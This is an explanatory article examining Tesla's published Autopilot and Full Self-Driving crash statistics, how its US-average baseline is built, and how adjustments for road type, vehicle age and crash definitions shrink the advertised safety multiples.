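# Tesla's Vehicle Safety Report and the disputes over Autopilot and Full Self-Driving crash statistics

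## What does Tesla publish, and what does it claim?

The Vehicle Safety Report is a page of crash statistics that the American carmaker Tesla publishes about its own cars. Tesla posted the first figures in October 2018, according to the trade magazine Collision Repair Mag. The report focused on Autopilot, the company's older driver-assistance system, for seven years, and has focused on Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD (Supervised), since November 2025. Tesla has always reported that its cars travel further between crashes with the system engaged than without it, and much further than the average American car.

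Autopilot steers, brakes and accelerates, mainly on highways. FSD (Supervised) also drives on city streets, where it handles traffic lights, roundabouts and turns at intersections. SAE International, an engineering standards body, defines systems like these as Level 2, meaning that the car controls steering and speed together but a human must watch the road throughout and step in when necessary. Crash statistics for either system therefore describe the combined performance of the car and its supervising driver. *Tesla's own data confirms Autopilot safety regressed in 2025* (2025), by the news site Electrek, describes the comparison as Autopilot plus humans against humans.

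A crash rate is the number of crashes divided by exposure, which is the number of miles driven during which any crash would have been counted. Tesla usually publishes the inverse, miles per crash, so a higher number is better. Five million miles per crash equals 20 crashes per 100 million miles.

Two crash rates can differ for reasons unrelated to the system being studied, which statisticians call confounding. Road type is an obvious example. In Tesla's *Article 39* dashboard, a set of studies prepared for European regulators, highways account for 63% of FSD miles in North America in 2025 but only 46% of manual miles in cars with active safety features. Highways have fewer crashes per mile than city streets, so part of any gap in crash rates would exist even if FSD had no effect.

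### The quarterly report, 2018 to 2025

The first Vehicle Safety Report covered the third quarter of 2018. Tesla reported miles driven per crash in three categories: with Autopilot engaged, without Autopilot but with active safety features, and with neither. Active safety features, such as automatic emergency braking, warn or intervene while a person drives. For the fourth quarter of 2020, Teslarati quotes Tesla's figures as 3.45 million miles per crash with Autopilot, 2.05 million with active safety features only and 1.27 million with neither, against 484,000 for the United States as a whole.

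Tesla used the three categories until early 2021. The civil engineer Noah Goodall (2024) reports in *A note on Tesla's revised safety report crash rates* that Tesla then switched to two, with and without Autopilot, and in January 2023 revised all its earlier figures to match. His tables also include the original figures. In the first quarter, cars with active safety features crashed slightly more often than cars without them, at 52.1 against 49.5 crashes per 100 million miles. In every later quarter for which Tesla gave both figures, cars with the features crashed less often.

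The table below gives selected quarterly figures. The 2018 figures appear in Nedelea's *Tesla Says Autopilot Is Getting Better. But It's Crashing More* (2025), the 2022 figures in Tesla's *The Bigger Picture on Autopilot Safety* (2024), the early 2024 and early 2025 figures in Electrek, and the last row in Tesla North's *Tesla Q3 2025 Safety Report*.

| Quarter | Miles per crash, Autopilot | Miles per crash, Teslas without Autopilot | Miles per crash, US average |
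|---|---|---|---|
| Q3 2018 | 3.35 million | 1.92 million | 481,000 |
| Q4 2022 | 4.85 million | 1.40 million | 652,000 |
| Q1 2024 | 7.63 million | 955,000 | 670,000 |
| Q1 2025 | 7.44 million | 1.51 million | 702,000 |
| Q3 2025 | 6.36 million | 993,000 | 702,000 |

Between the first row and the last, Autopilot's advantage over other Teslas in miles per crash grew from 1.7 times to 6.4 times. Only about half of that growth came from Autopilot's figure, which nearly doubled, and the rest came from a drop of nearly half in the comparison group's.

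The figure for that comparison group also moved in ways that are hard to explain. Electrek lists 955,000 miles per crash without Autopilot in the first quarter of 2024 and 1.45 million in the second. In 2025 it fell from 1.51 million in the first quarter to 963,000 in the second. Seasonal effects can't explain a rise one year and a fall the next between the same two quarters. Chance is also an unlikely explanation. By Tesla's later count, its North American customers drove about 6.8 billion miles manually with active safety features in the first quarter of 2025. If the quarterly report was based on similar mileage, it covered about 4,500 crashes, and chance would shift a count of that size by around 3%. Something else must have changed, whether in the fleet, the driving or the way data was recorded.

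Tesla did not publish the number of crashes or miles behind its averages, so nobody outside the company could calculate a margin of error for a figure or combine several quarters correctly. Nedelea, writing for the car site InsideEVs, says Tesla also did not disclose how often Autopilot disengaged, how often drivers had to take over, or how many of the miles were on highways.

### What counts as a crash

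Each Tesla automatically sends the company its mileage with Autopilot active and in manual driving, as well as an alert when it crashes. Three rules determine which of these data enter the statistics.

InsideEVs' *Tesla Vehicle Safety Report Q2 2021* reproduces Tesla's statement that it counts every crash in which "an airbag or other active restraint deployed". Tesla has said that in practice this includes nearly any crash at about 12 miles per hour or more. The threshold excludes parking-lot scrapes and light bumps. It is the same for every Tesla, so it doesn't obviously distort comparisons within the fleet, but federal crash data use a different threshold.

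Tesla counts a crash as an Autopilot crash even if Autopilot switched off up to five seconds before impact. Without this rule, a crash would be counted as manual driving if the driver took over or the system disengaged just before the collision. Critics dispute whether five seconds is long enough.

Tesla counts crashes regardless of fault. If another driver rear-ends a Tesla on Autopilot hard enough to activate a restraint, it counts as an Autopilot crash. If anything, this probably weakens Tesla's case, because every category includes crashes that no driver or system in the Tesla could have prevented, and these bring the rates closer together.

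### The redesign of November 2025

In November 2025 Tesla replaced the quarterly Autopilot number with a longer report on FSD (Supervised). The new report separates highway from non-highway driving and major from minor collisions. *Tesla releases detailed safety report after Waymo co-CEO called for more data* quotes Tesla's definition of a major collision as one in which airbags "or other non-reversible pyrotechnic restraints" deploy. Such restraints, which include seat-belt tensioners, are fired by an explosive charge and work only once. Minor collisions are less severe. Tesla's European filing describes low-severity collisions as events in which the car's restraint controller nearly deployed the restraints. Tesla still applies the five-second rule. It updates the figures each quarter, but each update now covers the previous twelve months, which smooths out some of the variation seen in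 the old series.

Tesla had issued a crash rate for FSD before. According to Teslarati, the company's 2022 Impact Report, an annual publication on its social and environmental effects, gave 0.31 crashes per million miles, mostly off the highway, for cars with the test version of FSD. It made a single comparison, to the average American's rate of 1.53, which is about five times as high.

According to *Tesla fsd safety data flaws misleading*, the November 2025 report gave around 5.1 million miles per major collision and 1.5 million per minor one with FSD engaged. For minor collisions, Tesla compared this with a baseline of one every 229,000 miles, a figure that Fortune (2026) later used to judge Tesla's robotaxis. In *New Tesla FSD safety data*, the safety researcher Philip Koopman quotes the resulting headlines, including "7x fewer minor collisions" and "5x fewer off-highway collisions", and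 says he considers them marketing.

The totals behind the averages also appeared in February 2026. Drive Tesla Canada's *Tesla Releases New FSD Safety Stats After Crossing 8.2 Billion Miles Driven* (2026) gives the totals for the United States and Canada, and Internet Info Agency (2026) gives the exact count for manual driving with active safety features. The last column of the table is calculated from the other columns.

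| | Major collisions | Miles | Miles per major collision | Major collisions per 100 million miles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FSD (Supervised) | 830 | 4.4 billion | 5.3 million | 19 |
| Manual driving, active safety features | 16,131 | 35 billion | 2.2 million | 46 |
| Manual driving, no active safety features | 250 | 214 million | 855,000 | 117 |
| US average | nearly 5 million | 3.3 trillion | 660,000 | 152 |

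Now that counts are available, a reader can rule out chance as the reason FSD's rate is 59% below that of manual driving with active safety features. Chance would move a total of 830 by only about 7% in either direction.

The size of the advantage depends heavily on the comparison group. FSD's miles per major collision are eight times the US average, six times those of Teslas without active safety features, and 2.4 times those of Teslas with them. The comparison with Teslas without these features deserves the least weight. Tesla's European filing says they are mainly early Model S and Model X vehicles, which never had the equipment. They account for well under 1% of the manual miles in the table.

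Later updates have changed the figures only slightly. In July 2026 the Chinese technology site IT之家, in *特斯拉公布欧洲FSD最新安全数据* (2026), gave Tesla's American figures as 5.5 million miles per major collision with FSD and 2.2 million in manual driving with active safety features. For minor collisions they were 1.6 million and 717,000. Tesla also announced that month that FSD was more than 5.2 times as safe as manual driving in five European Union countries. That claim rests on far less driving, with no major collisions on the highway and six collisions elsewhere. Chance could easily have made that count three or ten instead of six.

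Tesla updated its figures again in October 2026. The newsletter article *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (Motorhead, 2026) reports that Tesla now advertises nine times fewer major collisions with FSD than with human drivers. It also finds that miles per collision have been falling in Tesla's own reports. Both can be true, partly because Tesla's mix of roads has changed. Non-highway driving made up 42% of the miles in the October report, up from 36% in November 2025, and a growing share of city driving lowers miles per collision even if FSD is no worse on any given road. The advertised multiple also depends on the figure Tesla uses for the average American.

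### Tesla's own case

Tesla's argument begins with the amount of driving in its data, which few road safety studies have matched. Tesla says its manually driven US fleet has over three million cars, spread across every state, and covers more than 30 billion miles a year. FSD mileage is smaller but growing fast. Tesla North reported about 14 million miles a day in the third quarter of 2025, and Electrek reported roughly 29 million a day by late April 2026.

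Tesla also defends the way it collects the data. Its 2020 Impact Report called the collection "accurate and conservative" because each car records its exact mileage in each mode and its exact state at the moment of a crash, without anyone having to fill in a form or call the police. Government statistics depend on those reports and calls, and Tesla cites a federal estimate that 60% of crashes with only property damage, and 32% of those with injuries, are never reported to the police.

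Tesla's most important comparison is between FSD and manual driving in its own cars, which it calls the "most direct and statistically valid comparison setup". The reasoning is sound, within limits, because both groups are Teslas with the same kind of sensors, the same threshold for a major collision and the same way of sending data to Tesla. If some crashes go unrecorded, but in the same proportion in both groups, the ratio between their crash rates does not change. Tesla also compares FSD with a US average, which it estimates from federal figures for miles traveled and crashes in which a car was towed. It concedes that the assumptions behind this estimate could make the result too high or too low, but says its conclusion does not depend on the estimate.

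In Tesla's figures, cars with FSD engaged crash least often, cars with only active safety features crash more, and cars with neither crash most. In its 2024 statement on Autopilot, a reply to a Washington Post article, Tesla said more generally that the more automation supports the driver, the safer everyone on the road is. It concluded that withholding such systems from a wider public would be "morally indefensible".

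Comparing cars within the fleet does not make the two kinds of driving alike, because drivers choose when to engage FSD. Tesla says it processed its data as little as possible to avoid introducing bias. That protects it from the charge of manipulating the numbers, but it also leaves any confounding in place. Tesla was franker with European regulators than it is on its public page. It told them that its fleet-wide studies do not control for traffic density, weather, time of day or the complexity of the situation, and it described the results as "observational associations", not as causal estimates.

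### The public versions

Tesla's executives have been less careful. In a letter published in June (Senator Markey's office, 2026), Senators Edward Markey and Richard Blumenthal cite several of the executives' statements from a Reuters investigation. After Tesla launched its robotaxi service in Austin, the chief financial officer reportedly said that a car using FSD was "10x safer" than one with a human driver. The chair of the board repeated this at a shareholder meeting. Elon Musk, the chief executive, showed a chart with the claim "85% less crashes".

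Musk's figure of an 85% reduction means about one crash where there would have been seven, which is roughly what Tesla's November 2025 report gives for FSD against the US average. The "10x" figure is harder to match to FSD. Tesla's report for the first quarter of 2025 gives a ratio just above ten (7.44 million miles per crash against 702,000), but that is for Autopilot, which drivers use mainly on highways. Tesla had made the same claim for Autopilot in its 2024 statement, "~10X safer than US average", which also put Autopilot at about five times safer than a Tesla driven without it.

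All of the larger numbers come from comparisons with the average American driver. Tesla's 2025 Impact Report makes the same comparison. According to IT之家's *特斯拉2025报告* (2026), the report puts major collisions with driver assistance at one-eighth of the US average and minor ones at one-seventh. Ashok Elluswamy, who leads Tesla's AI work, gave a much smaller multiple when he compared FSD with manual driving in July 2026. Basenor's *Tesla FSD Now 2x Safer Than Manual Driving Across 12B Miles* reports it as two, close to the 2.5 that Tesla's figures for that month give for major collisions within its own fleet.

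## Is the comparison with the average American driver fair?

The largest multiples Tesla advertises all depend on one number, the distance an average American vehicle travels between major collisions. In the February 2026 figures it is about 660,000 miles. No government agency publishes this number, but Tesla estimates it from two public federal sources, so outsiders can check this half of the comparison.

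### How Tesla builds the average

Tesla calculates its figure for the average American driver by dividing the total miles driven by the number of vehicles involved in crashes. The mileage is the Federal Highway Administration's (FHWA) estimate of how far all motor vehicles in the country travel each year. The crash count comes from the Crash Investigation Sampling System (CISS), run by the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety regulator. CISS investigators study a sample of tow-away crashes, which are crashes recorded by police in which at least one passenger vehicle was towed from the scene. NHTSA then scales the sample up to the whole country.

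For 2024, FHWA's *Highway Statistics 2024* (2026) puts total travel at 3,294,031 million miles. NHTSA's *Overview of the 2024 Crash Investigation Sampling System* (2025) estimates from 5,094 investigated crashes that 4,989,713 vehicles were in tow-away crashes. Dividing the miles by the vehicles gives 660,164 miles per vehicle in a tow-away crash, the same US average that Basenor's *Tesla FSD Safety Data* lists from Tesla's February report. The same calculation with 2023 data gives 698,781 miles, the average in Tesla North's *Tesla Adds Real-Time FSD Miles Counter With Big Safety Claims* (2025).

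Tesla considered two other federal databases. One samples police-reported crashes of every severity, and about 72% of its 2023 crashes damaged only property. The other covers only fatal crashes. Tesla chose CISS because its crashes are closest in severity to Tesla's major collisions and because it includes crashes whether or not anyone was hurt. CISS is a sensible choice among the three. The broader sample would have made Tesla look better by adding millions of lighter crashes to the average driver's record.

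The federal mileage also includes trucks, buses and motorcycles, while 95% of the vehicles in the crash count are passenger vehicles. Limiting both figures to passenger vehicles gives about 615,000 miles per crash, which would have raised Tesla's multiple by 7%.

The US average also has sampling error, which affects the headline comparison. NHTSA's margin of error for the 2024 vehicle count is about ±11% at the 95% confidence level. Between November 2025 and February 2026, FSD's multiple of the US average rose from 7.3 to 8.0, but FSD's own miles per major collision improved by less than 4%. More than half of the rise came from the fall in the US average, and chance could explain the difference between the crash estimates behind that fall.

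CISS has no highway breakdown that matches Tesla's, so Tesla estimates one using data from its own cars. It takes the ratio of manually driven Teslas' crash rate on highways to their rate on all roads, then applies that ratio to the US average. It does the same for other roads. In November 2025 this gave the baselines that Koopman quotes, 1.5 million miles per major collision on highways and 505,000 elsewhere.

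The method assumes that highway driving is safer than other driving by the same proportion for the average American as for a Tesla owner, and that both drive a similar share of their miles on highways. The two baselines are consistent with the overall average only if about 42% of American miles are on highways. Interstates carry 26%, according to FHWA, and other freeways add an amount that its table does not show separately. Even if interstates were the only highways, correcting the split would raise both baselines by only about 15%. An error in the assumed difference in risk could have a larger effect, and the federal data Tesla uses cannot be used to check that assumption.

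Tesla estimates its baseline for minor collisions in a similar way. It takes the ratio of minor to major collisions in its manually driven fleet, about three to one, and applies it to the US average for major collisions. The ratio must come from newer Teslas, because Tesla says its cars without active safety features do not log the near-deployments that define a minor collision. The claim of "7x fewer minor collisions" is therefore not based on a count of minor collisions among average drivers, and any error in the average for major collisions also affects it.

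Tesla defends these ratios by citing the size and spread of its fleet and the popularity of the Model Y, the second-bestselling non-pickup in the country in 2023 and 2024. Those facts make the ratios precise, but Tesla's cars and owners are not typical just because there are many of them across the country.

### Airbag crashes against tow-away crashes

Tesla's major collisions are essentially crashes in which an airbag deployed. The federal count is broader because it includes tow-away crashes without an airbag deployment, and because it counts every vehicle in a tow-away crash, including those that weren't towed.

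Many cars need a tow after a crash that deployed no airbag, for example because a wheel broke. CISS includes vehicles towed "for any reason", and NHTSA found no injuries in 55% of the 2024 tow-away crashes.

Second, the federal count includes vehicles that drove away. NHTSA's *Overview of the 2023 Crash Investigation Sampling System* (2024) estimates that 4.4 million passenger vehicles were in tow-away crashes, but only about 3.35 million drivers were in passenger vehicles that needed a tow. Roughly a quarter of the vehicles apparently did not need one. If a Tesla hits another car lightly and only the other car needs a tow, Tesla's count omits the crash, but the federal method would count both vehicles.

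Koopman pointed out in November 2025 that Tesla's report mentions the difference in definitions but does not seem to adjust for it. In May 2026 Reuters published an estimate of how much the difference affects the comparison. Because the federal data also record airbag deployments, Marco Benedetti, a University of Michigan researcher and former NHTSA statistician, could count only airbag crashes for both Teslas and the average vehicle. He found that Teslas using driver assistance traveled about three times as far between such crashes as the average vehicle, not the ten times Tesla had claimed. Two other traffic safety researchers checked his calculations and agreed.

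Benedetti's threefold result corrects the tenfold claim that Tesla executives made in 2025, which came from data that included Autopilot. It does not directly correct the later sevenfold and eightfold claims for FSD alone, although Tesla makes the same mismatched comparison there. Benedetti also does not regard threefold as the technology's true effect, because his calculation leaves other flaws uncorrected. For example, Autopilot is used mostly on highways, and Teslas are much newer than the average car.

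Some of the remaining errors could make the threefold figure too low. Tesla's count includes crashes in which only a seat-belt tensioner fired, so it is slightly broader than a count of airbag crashes. CISS also omits crashes that nobody reported to the police, whereas Teslas transmit crash data automatically. If tow-away crashes went unreported at the rate that federal estimates cited by Tesla give for all crashes, the true national count would be about double the CISS count. The real shortfall is probably much smaller, since those estimates include many minor crashes that don't require a tow.

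Senators Markey and Blumenthal repeated the objection in their June 2026 letter and added that Tesla may have chosen the misleading figure intentionally, since a better one was available. The evidence for intent is weak, because Tesla explains on its page that its baseline uses tow-away crashes. But Tesla does not mention the airbag records in the same database in that explanation, and it did not respond to detailed questions from Reuters.

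### New cars against old cars

The average Tesla is 4.1 years old, compared with 12.8 years for the average US vehicle, according to S&P Global Mobility data that Reuters cites. In the years between, most carmakers added features such as automatic emergency braking and blind-spot monitoring across their models. "Any new car is dramatically safer than a 12-year-old car," Koopman told Reuters.

Koopman therefore argues that few people need to know how a Tesla compares with the national average. Car shoppers need to know how it compares with other new cars of similar price and equipment, while Tesla owners need to know whether their car is safer with FSD on or off. For owners, he replaces the US average with Tesla's figure for manual driving with active safety features. On the November 2025 highway figures, this reduces FSD's advantage from 5.9 times to 1.8 times, before any correction for the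 other problems he lists.

Insurance data give a rough idea of how much a car's age matters. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarizes a study of 25.3 million miles driven by Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company. Waymo had 88% fewer property-damage claims than human-driven cars overall and 86% fewer than the latest generation of human-driven cars. For bodily-injury claims, the reductions were 92% and 90%.

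These percentages imply that the latest human-driven cars had about 14% fewer property-damage claims and 20% fewer injury claims than human-driven cars overall. Koopman is right about the direction of the bias, but a difference of that size would explain only a small part of an eightfold gap. The effect on airbag crashes could be larger, since many insurance claims follow less severe collisions. But some safety improvements in new cars protect people during a crash without reducing the number of crashes.

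Tesla partly addresses the age problem by publishing a separate figure for its older cars. In its European filing, Tesla calls these cars the most representative comparison to the average vehicle, because they lack modern driver aids and the average vehicle in North America is 12.6 years old. Koopman finds this plausible for highways but not for other roads. In the November 2025 report, older Teslas traveled 776,000 miles per major collision off the highway, against 505,000 for the US average. He suggests that Tesla's drivers may be better or drive in safer places, or that Tesla may be missing crashes. The mismatch between airbag and tow-away crashes could also explain the gap.

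### What makes up the eightfold headline

The headline comparison can be split into three steps using the February 2026 figures. The steps below are calculated from the unrounded figures Basenor lists, and Tesla does not present its results this way.

| Step | Miles per major collision | Factor |
|---|---|---|
| US average to older Teslas without active safety features | 660,164 to 855,132 | 1.3 |
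| Older Teslas to newer Teslas with active safety features, both driven manually | 855,132 to 2,175,763 | 2.5 |
| Newer Teslas driven manually to Teslas with FSD engaged | 2,175,763 to 5,300,676 | 2.4 |
| All three steps | 660,164 to 5,300,676 | 8.0 |

Only the last step compares FSD with no FSD in similar cars. The middle step, which is the largest, does not involve FSD. It includes the benefit of active safety features and any other differences between the two groups of cars and their owners. It is also based on just 250 collisions in the older cars, so chance alone could put the factor anywhere from about 2.2 to 2.9.

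Only the first step compares airbag crashes with tow-away crashes, so Benedetti's correction would apply only there. If the average American vehicle travels about three times as far between airbag crashes as between tow-away crashes, it goes around two million miles between airbag crashes. Manually driven Teslas with active safety features go 2.2 million. The headline ratio would then fall to slightly more than 2.4.

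This result would mean that fairly new Teslas, driven manually, have airbag crashes about as often as an average vehicle three times their age. That is hard to reconcile with the critics' own argument that any new car is dramatically safer. Either the airbag correction is too large, or something about Tesla's drivers or their driving cancels out the benefit of newer cars. Koopman notes that Tesla's insurance losses are unremarkable, which fits the second explanation but does not establish it.

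Tesla replies that the US average "simply reinforces" what the comparison within its own fleet shows. That is logically sound, because the fleet comparison's factor of 2.4 does not use the average. But this defends only a claim of 2.4 times, and Tesla advertises much larger multiples. As Tesla says, some errors in the average favor it and others count against it, but they differ in size. Including trucks and motorcycles makes Tesla's advantage look 7% smaller, whereas the mismatched crash definitions make it look three times as large, according to Reuters. Unreported crashes are the only error against Tesla that might offset much of that increase.

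Tesla also relies on the national comparison when it says FSD could save more than 32,000 lives and prevent 1.9 million injuries a year. Researchers told Reuters that this estimate assumes Teslas with FSD would replace every vehicle in the country, including freight trucks and motorcycles, and that each Tesla would be at least seven times as safe as the vehicle it replaced.

### How Waymo makes the comparison

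Waymo's benchmark is a useful contrast with Tesla's. Reuters reports that Waymo compares its cars with human-driven cars in the same cities, adjusts for the types of roads and neighborhoods they travel through, and matches specific outcomes such as airbag deployments. It also publishes the results in peer-reviewed journals. But Waymo's taxis drive without a human at the wheel, so their results are weak evidence about FSD with a supervising driver.

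In an early study covering 7.1 million miles, Kusano and colleagues corrected the human crash rate for vehicle type, road type and unreported crashes. They found 55% fewer police-reported crashes and 80% fewer crashes with a reported injury. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) describes how they later extended the comparison to 56.7 million miles and eleven types of crash. The largest reduction was in collisions between vehicles at intersections.

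Waymo has a commercial interest in these results, as Tesla does in its own, but an outside group has reached a similar conclusion. For *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety started with the crash reports that companies must file with NHTSA. It removed duplicates and events that were not real crashes on public roads, then judged which of the rest an ordinary driver would have reported to the police. Only 22% of the 736 remaining crashes, from all companies, met that standard. Without this step, the study would have compared minor scrapes by driverless cars with more serious crashes by humans, the reverse of the mismatch that favors Tesla.

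After these corrections, Waymo had 68% fewer crashes per mile than human drivers in the same places. The reduction was 76% in Phoenix but 35% in San Francisco, and in Austin, where the sample was small, Waymo's rate was 4% higher than the human rate. Because Tesla uses a single national average, readers can't tell whether FSD's advantage varies as much from place to place.

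## Does the advantage remain when Teslas are compared on similar roads?

Manually driven Teslas are a better comparison for Autopilot and FSD than the average American car, but they are driven on a different mix of roads. Correcting for Autopilot's heavy use on highways requires knowing how each group's miles divide between highways and other roads, and how much higher the crash rate is on other roads. Tesla's quarterly Autopilot reports gave neither figure, so outsiders had to take both from other studies.

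### Correcting the Autopilot figures

In Forbes in October 2020, Brad Templeton adjusted Tesla's figures for road type and found that Autopilot's advantage shrank substantially. His correction was probably too small, because he used fatal crashes to estimate how dangerous highways are compared with other roads. Highway crashes happen at higher speeds and are more often fatal, so counting only fatal crashes makes highways look more dangerous than counting all crashes would.

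In *Normalizing Crash Risk of Partially Automated Vehicles under Sparse Data*, Goodall (2023) instead used crash rates from Tesla's original reports for the third quarter of 2018 to the first quarter of 2021. He compared Autopilot to manual driving with active safety features.

Goodall took his figures for road use from a Massachusetts Institute of Technology study of 28 vehicles, 25 of them Teslas with Autopilot. The vehicles covered 323,384 miles, many of them around Boston. Goodall treated roads with speed limits of 55 miles per hour or more as highways, and these accounted for 93% of Autopilot miles and 30% of manual miles. To compare crash risk on highways and other roads, he used a national study that recorded 3,500 people driving their own cars between 2012 and 2014. It found 386 crashes per 100 million miles on highways and 776 on other roads, or 2.01 times as many.

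These numbers are enough to standardize the crash rates, which means recalculating them as if both groups had driven the same mix of roads. If *h* is the share of a group's miles on highways and *k* is the ratio of the crash rate off highways to the rate on them, then:

highway rate = overall rate ÷ [*h* + *k* × (1 − *h*)]

In the first quarter of 2021, Autopilot had 23.9 crashes per 100 million miles. Dividing by 0.93 + 2.01 × 0.07, or 1.07, gives a highway rate of 22.3. Goodall then assumed the national study's mix of roads, with 28% of miles on highways, and multiplied by 0.28 + 2.01 × 0.72 to get 38.6. Manual driving had 48.8 crashes per 100 million miles, and the same steps raise that only to 49.5, because its mix of roads was already close to the national one. The adjustment reduces Autopilot's advantage for the quarter from 51% fewer crashes to 22% fewer.

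Averaged over all eleven quarters, the adjustment shrinks Autopilot's advantage from 43% to 10%. In the second and fourth quarters of 2019, Autopilot's adjusted crash rate is 7% and 9% higher than the manual rate. The adjusted advantage averages about 2% through the end of 2019 and about 19% after that.

In *Assessing the Impact of Driver Assistance Technology* (2024), Lennox, Scully and colleagues at the consultancy Exponent found a similar improvement over a longer period. They applied Goodall's method to later Tesla data to estimate the manual crash rate on highways alone. Autopilot's crash rate was initially about 21% below that estimate, a statistically significant difference, and the gap widened over time. They did not adjust Autopilot's rate, even though it includes some non-highway driving, which makes the comparison slightly unfavorable to Tesla. But they also relied on Goodall's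 ratio of 2.01.

Goodall separately adjusted for age using a 2018 survey of 424 Tesla owners. In that survey, 0.7% of owners were under 25, compared with 12% of licensed drivers, and in the national study drivers under 25 crashed nearly three times as often per mile as those aged 40 to 54. If Tesla's drivers had the same ages as American drivers overall, its reported crash rates would be about 11% higher. Goodall had no data on whether Autopilot users differ in age from other Tesla drivers, so he raised the Autopilot and manual rates by the same percentage. The adjustment reduces Tesla's advantage over the national average but does not change the comparison between Autopilot and manual driving.

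### How much depends on the ratio

The ratio of 2.01 comes from a broad class of crashes, including any with about $1,500 of damage. Goodall chose this class as the closest match to Tesla's definition, but acknowledged that it was unlikely to match perfectly. The national study recorded 668 such crashes per 100 million miles, more than thirteen times Tesla's manual rate, so many of them must have been too light to deploy an airbag.

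For airbag crashes alone, the same study found almost no difference between roads, with 29 per 100 million miles on highways and 26 elsewhere. The study covered about 35 million miles, so those rates represent roughly nine airbag crashes, about three of them on highways, which makes the estimate very weak.

Tesla's European filing has a much larger sample. From January to October 2025, North American Teslas driven manually with active safety features had 2,430 major collisions in 11.4 billion highway miles and 10,238 in 13.6 billion miles on other roads. The collision rate was about 3.5 times as high on other roads as on highways.

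The table applies each ratio to the first quarter of 2021. All the results except Goodall's 22% are new calculations using his formula. The last column replaces his 30% highway share for manual driving with 46%, the share in Tesla's 2025 data.

| Ratio of crash rates, off highways to on highways | Autopilot against manual driving, 30% of manual miles on highways | Autopilot against manual driving, 46% of manual miles on highways |
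|---|---|---|
| 0.9 (national study, airbag crashes) | 54% fewer crashes | 53% fewer |
| 2.01 (Goodall) | 22% fewer | 29% fewer |
| 3.5 (Tesla's manual driving, 2025) | 15% more | 2% fewer |

The ratio of 3.5 deserves far more weight than 0.9 because it comes from thousands of collisions and uses Tesla's own crash threshold. It comes from a later period, and Tesla counts only limited-access roads as highways, whereas Goodall included any road with a high enough speed limit. The difference in road definitions matters little, because Tesla's ratio would still be 3.2 if every arterial (main through road) counted as a highway.

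The higher highway share of manual miles helps Tesla. Nearly all the cars in the MIT study had Autopilot, so their drivers may have driven few highway miles manually, while Tesla's whole fleet includes owners who drive on highways without Autopilot. With Tesla's own values for both inputs, Autopilot's advantage almost disappears, even though this was its second-best quarter of the eleven before any adjustment. The higher ratio lowers the estimated manual crash rate on highways by 38%, which would also erase the 21% starting advantage that Lennox and colleagues found, but not Autopilot's improvement over time.

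### FSD on four types of road

FSD crash rates can be compared directly by road type because the dashboard Tesla prepared for European regulators counts collisions and miles separately on highways, arterials, urban collectors (the busier streets within a town) and local access roads such as residential streets. The North American collision data cover January to October 2025, and Tesla froze them for an audit with the Dutch vehicle authority, RDW. The FSD figures include only cars with Hardware 4, the newest version of Tesla's onboard system.

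The rate ratio in the table is FSD's rate of major collisions divided by the rate for manual driving with active safety features, so 0.5 means half as many major collisions per mile with FSD. The ranges are Tesla's 95% confidence intervals, which account for random variation.

| Road type | Share of FSD miles | Share of manual miles | FSD major collisions | Rate ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highway | 63% | 46% | 142 | 0.55 (0.46–0.66) |
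| Arterial | 11% | 10% | 29 | 0.31 (0.22–0.45) |
| Urban collector | 22% | 33% | 162 | 0.50 (0.43–0.59) |
| Local access | 4% | 11% | 49 | 0.60 (0.45–0.79) |

FSD has a clear advantage on every type of road. Its overall advantage is larger than most of these ratios because a larger share of FSD miles are on highways. Across all roads, manual driving had 0.51 major collisions per million miles, about 2.5 times FSD's rate of 0.20.

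Tesla's four results can be combined into one standardized figure, though Tesla does not do this. Multiplying FSD's rate on each type of road by that road's share of manual miles, then adding the results, gives the rate FSD would have if its drivers used the same mix of roads as manual drivers. That rate is 0.26 major collisions per million miles. The adjustment reduces FSD's advantage from 2.5 times to about 1.9, or from 61% fewer major collisions to 48% fewer. Allowing for chance, the adjusted advantage is between about 1.7 and 2.2 times. For minor collisions, the same calculation reduces the advantage from 2.6 times to 2.1.

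Most of FSD's advantage over manual driving therefore remains after correcting for road type. Goodall's result for Autopilot was much less favorable, but his correction is less reliable because he had to infer crash rates by road type, whereas Tesla counted the crashes on each type.

The same calculation for a year earlier, January to October 2024, gives a smaller advantage of about 1.3 times. Before standardization, it was 2.1. The 1.3 estimate relies on only 106 FSD collisions, so the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 1.0 to 1.6. On local roads, FSD's collision rate was slightly higher than the manual rate in that period.

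Between 2024 and 2025, FSD's rate of major collisions fell by 40% or more on each type of non-highway road, although only the drop on urban collectors was statistically significant. On highways the rate rose by 17%, which could easily be chance. Tesla credits software updates for the improvement, which is plausible because manual driving improved much less over the same period. But FSD mileage also grew about 4.5 times, so the people using it and the trips they used it for probably changed too.

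Tesla has since added results from European customers. According to a news report carried by Euronext, Teslas in the Netherlands, Belgium, Denmark, Estonia and Lithuania had three collisions on highways and nine on other roads with FSD from April to August 2026, against 137 and 490 in manual driving. Alvarez (2026), in *Tesla opens its FSD Supervised evidence dashboard*, reports that these cars covered about 102 million kilometers with FSD and 1.3 billion in manual driving. Tesla claims 4.1 times fewer crashes with FSD, down from 5.2 in July, according to the same article.

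FSD drivers in Europe also did more of their driving on highways, 64% of their distance compared with 45% for manual drivers. Standardizing for that difference reduces FSD's advantage from 4.1 to about 3.1. With only twelve FSD collisions, the uncertainty from chance alone runs from about 1.7 to 5.6. The European results are consistent with the North American ones, but they include too few collisions to show that FSD has a larger advantage in Europe.

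Reuters' *Tesla presented misleading ‘Full Self-Driving’ safety data to European regulators* (2026) reports that independent traffic-safety researchers regard the self-published statistics Tesla showed Swedish and Dutch regulators as misleading marketing. The breakdown by road type answers one common objection to Tesla's headline figures, but it does not establish whether FSD caused the remaining difference.

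### Easier miles and different drivers

Two drives on the same type of road can carry very different risks. Tesla concedes to regulators that "residual confounding within road classes cannot be fully excluded" because its figures do not account for weather, traffic or time of day. Drivers also choose when to use FSD, rather than having it assigned at random as in an experiment, so trips with FSD may differ in risk from trips without it.

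Drivers have good reasons to choose FSD for easier trips. Tesla's manual warns that low light, rain, snow, direct sun and fog can significantly degrade FSD's performance. Koopman cites reports of FSD turning off in sun glare, which is also dangerous for human drivers. If a driver then drives the difficult stretch manually, those riskier miles and any crashes on them count as manual driving. The five-second rule corrects this only for crashes within five seconds of FSD switching off.

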